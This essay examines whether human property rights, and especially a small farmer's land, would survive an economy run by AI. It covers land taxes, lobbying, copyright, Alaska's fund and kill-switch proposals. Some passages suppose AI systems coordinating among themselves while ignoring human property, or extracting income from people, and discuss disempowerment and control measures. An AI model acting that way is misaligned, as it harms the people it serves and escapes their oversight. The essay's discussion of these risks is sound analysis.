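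In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*. It revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich pull further ahead unless wars, wasteful heirs or heavy taxes intervene. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, their returns fell and wages rose. They argue that this will stop once robots can do all the work, and nearly all income will go to whoever owns the robots. Without high taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs.

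Few people start in a good position. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About 50% of the poorer group's wealth is in real estate, usually their own homes, but most of a home's value comes from the building and its neighbours. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Unlike the farmer, most homeowners therefore do not own land that an AI firm badly wants.

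The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that the essay assumes, without saying so, that humans will go on owning most capital and controlling their investments, and that everyone will respect private property indefinitely, however much of it one person has. He thinks the essay's conclusion is basic mathematics if those assumptions hold, but that inequality among humans is the wrong thing to worry about if they don't.

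Patel has said that he and Trammell took no position on whether human property rights would survive, and their essay says it aims only to explore what follows from Piketty's model in an automated economy. That is a fair defence of its reasoning, but the essay also advises readers who want a share of the future to start accumulating capital as early as possible. This advice makes sense only if their property rights will still be honoured in the 22nd century.

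Mowshowitz also points out that a call for heavy taxes on wealth is hard to reconcile with an assumption of secure property. He calls such taxes the "nice" case of not respecting property. A government that has the power to tax AI owners for everyone's benefit can also use it to tax the farmer for the AI owners' benefit.

### A row in a database

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher and another critic of the essay, says a property right is often just a row in a database kept by a state or a company. The row matters because a state can detect violations, has the force to back the right, and is willing to enforce it independently. Economists usually assume all of this in their models. Kulveit argues that assuming stable property also means assuming something about who governs.

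Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky comparing a human's legal title in a world of superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Unlike the sea, though, powerful people and companies have often obeyed courts. Titles have protected weak owners for long periods when officials were prepared to enforce them, but the titles issued by New Zealand's land court made Māori land easier to lose.

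### When a government can do without its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and four others, gives a reason officials might stop protecting ordinary people. Governments now depend on citizens to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the offices, the army and the police. If AI takes over those roles, governments have less reason to represent them, even if every AI system does what its designers intended.

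Suppose a government spends 2 units a year on each citizen's health and schooling and collects 5 more in tax as a result. It would spend the money even if it cared only about revenue. If machines do the work instead and the extra tax falls to zero, the government will keep spending only if voters insist, or if officials care about citizens or fear unrest.

Duvenaud gave a historical version of this argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks competition between countries produced democracy and moral enlightenment contributed little. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies.

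Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing people's work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services. But citizens of both countries have very little say in how they are governed, so the comparison supports the worry about power better than the worry about poverty. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so existing institutions may matter a great deal, although Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes.

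Pensioners also don't fit the theory well. They no longer work and would be of little use in a war, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. They can vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But AI systems, or the people who own them, might never expect to be in the farmer's position.

Trammell and Patel acknowledge the danger but think democracy could outlast the need for human labour. In their view, power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy things, and AI may spread destructive power widely, for instance by helping more people make biological weapons. They suggest that societies could find deliberate ways to give ordinary people enough power to demand a say, much as people turned to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit.

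Kulveit answers, in a comment on the essay, that biological weapons endanger people much more than a government run largely by machines. If the threat did work, it would give the government a reason to see a large, free population as a liability. He also expects the other sources of popular control to weaken at about the same time as wages, because AI would replace human police and officials and could detect dissent early. He seems to be right about the weapons, at least. Threatening to release a virus would be a bad way for the farmer to protect her plot, because the virus would kill her neighbours and leave the data centres running.

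*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a better objection. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to the humans who own capital, and if they do earn wages, humans can tax more than half of those wages. On this view, some humans keep control, but economic power becomes concentrated among far fewer people. The farmer may not be one of them, and a small group of human owners could rewrite the law at her expense as easily as AI systems could.

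### A tax larger than the harvest

A tax based on market rents can grow larger than the farmer's harvest once AI firms want her land. If a firm would pay 100 units of food a year to rent her plot and the tax is 15% of that rent, she owes 15 units but can grow only 10. She can rent out the plot and keep 85 units, but she can no longer live on it. Colonial taxes in southern Africa similarly pushed people without cash into paid work.

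The tax doesn't need to be unusually high. At an interest rate of 5%, an income of 85 a year is worth about 1,700, so a tax of 15 is a little under 0.9% of the plot's value, close to what American homeowners pay on average. If the farmer needs 6 units to eat, any tax above 4 forces her to earn money some other way.

While several firms are bidding, she may not care. Suppose all but one leave and the tax stays at 15. If she farms, she falls 5 short of the tax every year. If she gives up the plot, she has only her labour. She will therefore accept any rent above 15, and a firm that offers 16 leaves her with 1. Without the tax, she would have turned down any rent below 10.

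This depends on officials continuing to value the land at what firms once offered. If they reassess it at the new rent of 16, the tax falls to 2.4, and she can refuse the offer and live on the remaining 7.6 of her harvest. So the method of valuation can matter as much as the rate. American states generally allow working farmland to be taxed on its value as a farm, and under such a rule she would owe only 1.5. But a legislature that wanted more land for data centres would have a reason to repeal the rule.

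Economists like land taxes because they do little damage to the economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain that the supply of land is generally fixed and its owners cannot move it abroad. Trammell and Patel add that the tax cannot exceed what the land would rent for, because then nobody would want to own it. For the farmer's plot, that limit is 100. If the tax is between 10 and 100, the plot is still worth owning, but her harvest doesn't cover the tax.

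The same tax could also protect her, depending on where the money goes. If the government shares the revenue equally and her plot is an average one, she gets 15 back and can carry on farming. But if rents double and the payment stays at 15, she owes 30 and is 5 short again. Growiec and colleagues expect that if taxes on capital fund a basic income, owners of capital will create this sort of gap by lobbying for payments that grow more slowly than their own revenue. The farmer would need enough political influence to win the payment and then to keep it rising.

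AI firms would differ in which taxes they prefer. When many firms bid for a fixed amount of land, a tenant firm pays 100 in rent whether or not the land is taxed, and the tax comes out of the farmer's share. A firm that rents its sites would therefore much rather see a government tax land than computing power. It could support a land tax, which economists recommend for respectable reasons, even though the tax could leave the farmer unable to live on her plot.

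### What AI companies ask for and what they get

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. The donors disagree about how to regulate AI, and neither group was set up to change the law of land ownership.

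Donors do not always get the laws they want. Several of the largest technology companies lobbied in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it, and in July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

Data-centre owners have had more success with taxes. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempts them from sales tax on servers and other equipment if they meet certain conditions. The legislature's auditors valued the exemption at $928 million in the 2023 financial year. It long predates the current AI boom, and legislators wanted the jobs and local tax revenue that data centres were supposed to bring, so it doesn't prove that anyone bought the law. Farmers get tax exemptions too, but an exemption can affect people who don't receive it. If it saves the AI firm 20 a year, the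 firm can bid 120 for the farmer's plot instead of 100, and her 15% tax rises from 15 to 18.

Governments are also offering AI companies public land. Joe Biden and Donald Trump each signed orders in 2025 to make federal sites available for data centres, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. No private owner loses land this way, and building there could take some pressure off farmland. People nearby may still have land condemned for the power lines.

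The copyright dispute is about property that AI companies have already used. Developers trained their systems on enormous numbers of books, usually without asking the authors. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the US government to protect companies' freedom to learn from copyrighted material. That June, in a case authors had brought against Anthropic, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on books the company had lawfully bought was "fair use", which requires no permission and no payment beyond the price of the book. He did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library. In September, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

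The settlement is good evidence that property law can still cost an AI company a lot of money. American law allows damages of as little as $750 for each work, so the authors got four times the minimum, before legal fees. But they were paid after the copying, and an author who would have refused $3,000 had no chance to do so. Under Alsup's ruling, an author also cannot stop a company from buying one copy and training on it. That is one trial judge's decision, and other courts may disagree. If it stands, authors will keep their copyrights but be unable to refuse a use that might eventually replace them, much as the farmer keeps title to land she cannot afford to farm. The farmer is worse off in one respect, because an author still has the book after someone copies it.

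### Why AI owners might defend property

AI companies need secure property because they own chips and buildings worth billions, rent land on long leases and depend on investors who expect to keep their shares. Assadi argues that robbing humans would damage confidence in property generally. In the comments on *on owning galaxies*, a LessWrong essay, one reader argues on more political grounds that rich people with a stake in the current order control AI companies and policymakers, and that a revolution would be as hard to organise during the arrival of AI as at any other time. Another reader replies that new elites have often used a change in technology to push out old ones, as industrialists did to the aristocracy.

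Neither of them considers owners who support property in general while changing the rules for other people's property. English landowners believed firmly in private property, but they used Parliament to abolish common rights. AI systems might make a similar distinction. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* points out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. It argues that AIs could respect one another's property in the same way while ignoring ours, particularly if they could inspect each other's minds to check who was trustworthy.

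AI owners' need for secure property would protect other owners better if the same rule covered both farmers and AI firms. A firm that owns its sites would fight a land tax that fell on everyone, but it would have no reason to fight one that exempted data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres shows that legislatures are willing to write such exemptions.

Disagreements between AI owners give other people some room to bargain. Growiec and colleagues survey taxes on robots, computing power, energy, the use of AI models, and land. Each would fall hardest on a different group of companies, so landowners, electricity companies and AI developers could be on different sides. But companies that disagree about everything else might still support taxing land that belongs to someone else.

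Voters have also beaten AI companies, most visibly over data centres, which have become an election issue. Local opponents have blocked or delayed many planned projects. These defeats show that rich companies cannot always get what they want. But they happened while local governments still depended on residents' votes, work and taxes, so they are weak evidence about a time when governments no longer do.

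One reader of *on owning galaxies* expects advanced AI systems to remain obedient, and expects their instructions to include not breaking national law. That would protect the farmer from theft. But if the law taxed her 15 units a year on a plot that grows 10, the same obedient systems would collect the tax.

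## Proposals for keeping land, energy and capital in human hands

A law that protects the farmer from a tax larger than her harvest helps only if AI owners cannot easily get it repealed. Assadi would protect people by giving AI systems property of their own to lose. Other proposals try to keep enough land, energy or capital with humans by limiting what AI firms can use, spreading ownership of AI companies more widely, or making some holdings very hard to take.

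### A limit on what AI can use

In the 2026 preface to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith asks for laws that would keep AI from using too much of the land and energy people need to live. He doesn't suggest a figure, and he doesn't go as far as the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

Such a limit keeps AI firms out of some of the bidding. Suppose ten landlords each rent a plot like the farmer's to a tenant, who grows 10 units of food a year. The first plot the firms get is worth 100 a year to them as a data centre site, the second 90, and so on down to 10 for the tenth. Without a limit, the firms outbid the tenants for nine plots.

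| Most plots AI firms may use | Plots growing food | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 550 |
| 7 | 3 | 520 |
| 4 | 6 | 400 |

A limit of seven triples the land growing food and reduces output by about 5%, because the firms lose only the plots they valued least. A limit of four reduces output by 27%.

More food on the market lowers food prices, which is what Smith cares about. But the limit does much less for the tenants. With seven of them evicted and only three plots left to farm, they will bid against each other. If the alternative is a job that pays 1, landlords can raise the rent from 4 to nearly 9, and the tenants who stay will keep little more than 1. A farmer who owns her plot can always live on her harvest, but if her land falls outside the quota she can't lease it to a firm.

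Taxing AI owners, which Smith mentions as an alternative, would reduce output less than a limit would. Without a limit, nine tenants each lose 5 units of income, so a tax of 45 units would compensate them all and leave output at 550. The limit has the advantage of being slower to undo. A government can stop payments in one budget, but if it lifts the limit, land under crops keeps producing food until somebody builds on it.

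The pressure to lift the limit would grow as AI improved. If every site became ten times as valuable to the firms, a limit of seven would cost 570 units a year instead of 30. A national limit also can't stop AI firms abroad from bidding up the world price of fuel or grain.

Smith thinks most governments would step in if people's lives were at stake. But he also mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Growing cash crops for distant buyers may have made it worse. Indians then lived under a colonial government they could not vote out.

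### Payments, funds and shares

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI concern capital rather than land. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort them by how much control people would have over the capital that produces their income. (Trammell also co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*.)

| Proposal | What people get | Who controls the capital | How a government could end it |
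|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash, paid from taxes | Private owners | Stop paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state owns | The state | Keep the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Each citizen | Confiscate or tax the shares |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can shut down | Each citizen, physically | Seize the machines before their owners react |

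Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by control but don't say outright how hard each would be to revoke, so the last column is an inference. They do say the kill switches would give people more secure control than shares alone. Governments could also provide universal basic services, such as free food and housing, but these would give people no more control over the capital than a basic income would.

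Owning shares in a company has an advantage over taxing it when the company can move abroad. If an AI firm leaves the country, the government may lose the tax that paid for a basic income, while shareholders still receive their dividends. But individual control of shares doesn't always give people more influence, because a democratic government that votes one large block may affect a company more than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote.

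People could also use a basic income to buy shares, or even a family farm. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might hand out capital instead of cash. People used to living on wages and trusting the state might save too little. Concentrated ownership could endanger everyone else. And one large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, particularly in private companies that small investors can't buy into.

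Kill switches would let people withhold property that already exists, which Leeson's African villagers could not do. If the tenant who lost his plot owned a machine that earned him 6 units a year, he could leave a thief with nothing by destroying it. But the threat is weak against a partial robbery. If an AI demanded 4 of the 6 units, he would have 2 left by giving in and nothing by destroying the machine. Shutting it down for a week is a more believable threat, since he would lose only a week's income, as he would in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit the idea may sound cartoonish, and warn that building destruction devices into critical infrastructure could be immensely risky.

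### Holdings that are hard to sell or seize

A person who owns shares can sell them too cheaply or lose them to a lender. Trammell and Ho therefore mention limits on selling basic capital and on borrowing against a future basic income. The comparison of American trust land with neighbouring plots suggested that such restrictions have a drawback, because owners who couldn't sell or mortgage their land used less of it.

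Community land trusts apply a similar restriction to housing. A trust is a non-profit organisation that owns land and leases it to people who buy only the houses on it. Buyers need smaller mortgages because they aren't buying the land, and the lease limits the resale price so that the next low-income buyer can afford the house.

These homeowners came through the American housing crisis well. *Stable Home Ownership in a Turbulent Economy* (Thaden, 2011) surveyed trusts across the country and obtained mortgage records from 62 of them. At the end of 2010, lenders were foreclosing on 0.46% of the trusts' 3,143 mortgages, or about 14 homes, compared with 4.63% in the wider market. The gap is more impressive because the trusts' buyers had low or moderate incomes, while the wider market included rich households.

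The trusts' national network commissioned the survey, and fewer than half of the organisations it contacted replied, so trusts with worse records may be missing from the results. Many trusts also checked buyers' loans in advance and dealt with lenders when an owner fell behind on payments. Of the owners who fell seriously behind in 2010, 82% kept or sold their homes with the trust's help. Smaller mortgages and this help may explain the low foreclosure rate better than the rule that keeps the land in the trust.

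A trust can also lose its land if it borrows. *New Communities* describes what many people call the first community land trust. Civil rights activists founded it in Georgia in 1969 to hold land "in perpetual trust" for Black farmers, whose landlords were evicting them for registering to vote. The next year the trust bought more than 5,600 acres for $1,080,000, mostly with borrowed money. Georgia's segregationist governor, Lester Maddox, blocked a federal grant for housing there, and for 15 years most of the farm's profits went towards the debt.

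Several years of drought followed. The US Department of Agriculture gave white farmers emergency loans and refused them to Black farmers, according to Equity Trust. New Communities had to sell 1,300 acres in the early 1980s and lost the rest to foreclosure in 1985. In 2009 it won $12 million in compensation for the discrimination, and two years later it bought a former plantation of about 1,600 acres, less than a third of what it had owned before. The trust had prevented individual farmers from selling the land but could not protect it from the trust's own creditors, and government discrimination helped to ruin the trust.

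Homestead exemptions stop most creditors from forcing families who own their land outright to sell their home. Texas passed one in 1839, when it was an independent republic, and soon wrote it into its state constitution, where it remains. In 1997, voters loosened it to let homeowners take out general loans against their homes, within limits. The exemption doesn't cover the mortgage a family took out to buy the home. It doesn't cover property tax either, so the farmer could still lose her plot if the tax were high enough.

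### Alaska's fund and its dividend

A constitution could also forbid anyone to take land without the owner's consent, or require payment well above the market price. Michigan's constitution requires the government to pay at least 125% of market value when it takes someone's main home, and legislators cannot repeal that rule on their own. A consent rule would protect the farmer better, but it would let one owner block a power line. Neither rule limits what the government can tax.

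Alaska has tested constitutional protection for half a century, though with money instead of land. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. Officials may only invest the principal, the money paid in, to earn income. Spending it would require another amendment, which needs two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. The fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

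Residents' yearly dividend has no such protection. The fund's investment income goes into an earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. Under a law from the early 1980s, eligible residents share half of 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five years. In 2016, legislators approved an estimated $1.362 billion under this formula, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it during a budget crisis. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

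A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment had allowed the legislature to commit the income to dividends permanently, without the governor being able to veto it. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, Justice Winfree (2017) explained why the state's supreme court disagreed. The framers of Alaska's constitution had banned reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance because they wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for the income coming out. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

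Politicians have set the amount ever since, usually late in the budget negotiations. According to Alaska Public Media (2017), the formula would have paid about $2,350 in 2017, a record in dollar terms, and residents got about half that. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reports that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation. The old formula would have paid roughly $3,800 in 2026. Legislators instead agreed on $1,000 plus $200 to help with energy costs, and the budget passed the state House by 21 votes to 19, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget*. The formula is still in state law, but legislators aren't obliged to follow it, according to the Juneau Empire.

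Under a separate rule, the state can withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, about $4 billion in the 2026–27 budget. Paying a $1,000 dividend to each of the more than 600,000 recipients takes only about 15% of that amount. Most of the rest, including money withheld from dividends, supports public services. Senator Bert Stedman wanted to spend extra revenue on schools that were "literally falling apart", according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The Senate's president argued that without the fund's money Alaskans would have to pay an income or sales tax.

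But a smaller dividend hurts poor people most. Leaving out the energy payment, the 2026 dividend is $2,800 less than the formula amount. That difference is 14% of a $20,000 income and 1.4% of a $200,000 income. Legislators may have had good reasons for the cut, but individual Alaskans could not refuse it.

Residents have no share of the fund that they can sell or leave to their children. If the state had divided the fund into personal accounts, each recipient would have nearly $150,000 at the fund's 2026 value. Legislators would have had to tax or confiscate the accounts openly to take that money, which is harder than approving a smaller payment. But some people would have spent their accounts or lost them to creditors, and people born later would have had no account unless someone left them one, whereas a collective fund preserves something for them.

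Even the principal, which can't be spent without a constitutional amendment, can lose value to inflation. It doesn't keep its own investment gains, so legislators have to top it up each year from the earnings reserve. If they stopped for ten years while prices rose 3% a year, the existing principal would lose about a quarter of its purchasing power. The fund's trustees want an amendment that would combine the principal with the earnings reserve and protect 95% of the total. This would make the fund safer but leave residents' income as uncertain as it is now. The legislature would still decide how to distribute the money, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation.

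### Who would enforce the protections

All these protections depend on a government that still answers to people. Limits on data centres need inspectors to enforce them, shareholders need courts to uphold their rights, and a constitutional amendment that requires a popular vote protects people only as long as the government counts their votes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government may stop answering to people once it no longer needs their work. Trammell and Ho add that people would also lose the power to hold strikes, which literacy and city life made easier to organise after the Industrial Revolution.

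Trammell and Ho nevertheless think the worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries support pensioners and disabled people. Each rich person also has a reason to keep paying tax, because other rich people's taxes fund a legal system that would punish anyone who stopped. But a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end that arrangement. Trammell and Ho compare relying on it to relying on robot owners to give money away every year because each expects the others to do so, a plan they have never seen anyone propose.

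Wide ownership of capital could help keep a government answerable. If a few people owned most of the capital, they might use it to build self-replicating drones and gain power over everyone else. Trammell and Ho compare wide ownership of capital to gun ownership, which the American Founders thought would protect an owner's neighbours from oppression as well as the owner.

Alaska offers a little evidence that people who expect a payment can defend it. The Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. This shows that voters have influence, but also that it weakens when no election is near. And people in Alaska still work, run the government and staff the police, so voters' influence may not last if people no longer do those things.

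Shares, like land, would probably be safest if citizens and AI owners held them under the same rules. But shares that citizens could not sell or use as collateral would be a separate class, and a legislature could target them without alarming other investors. A government could reduce this risk by putting ordinary shares into locked accounts. The restriction would then apply to the account, and each share would keep the same votes and dividends as any other. A later legislature could still tax the accounts.
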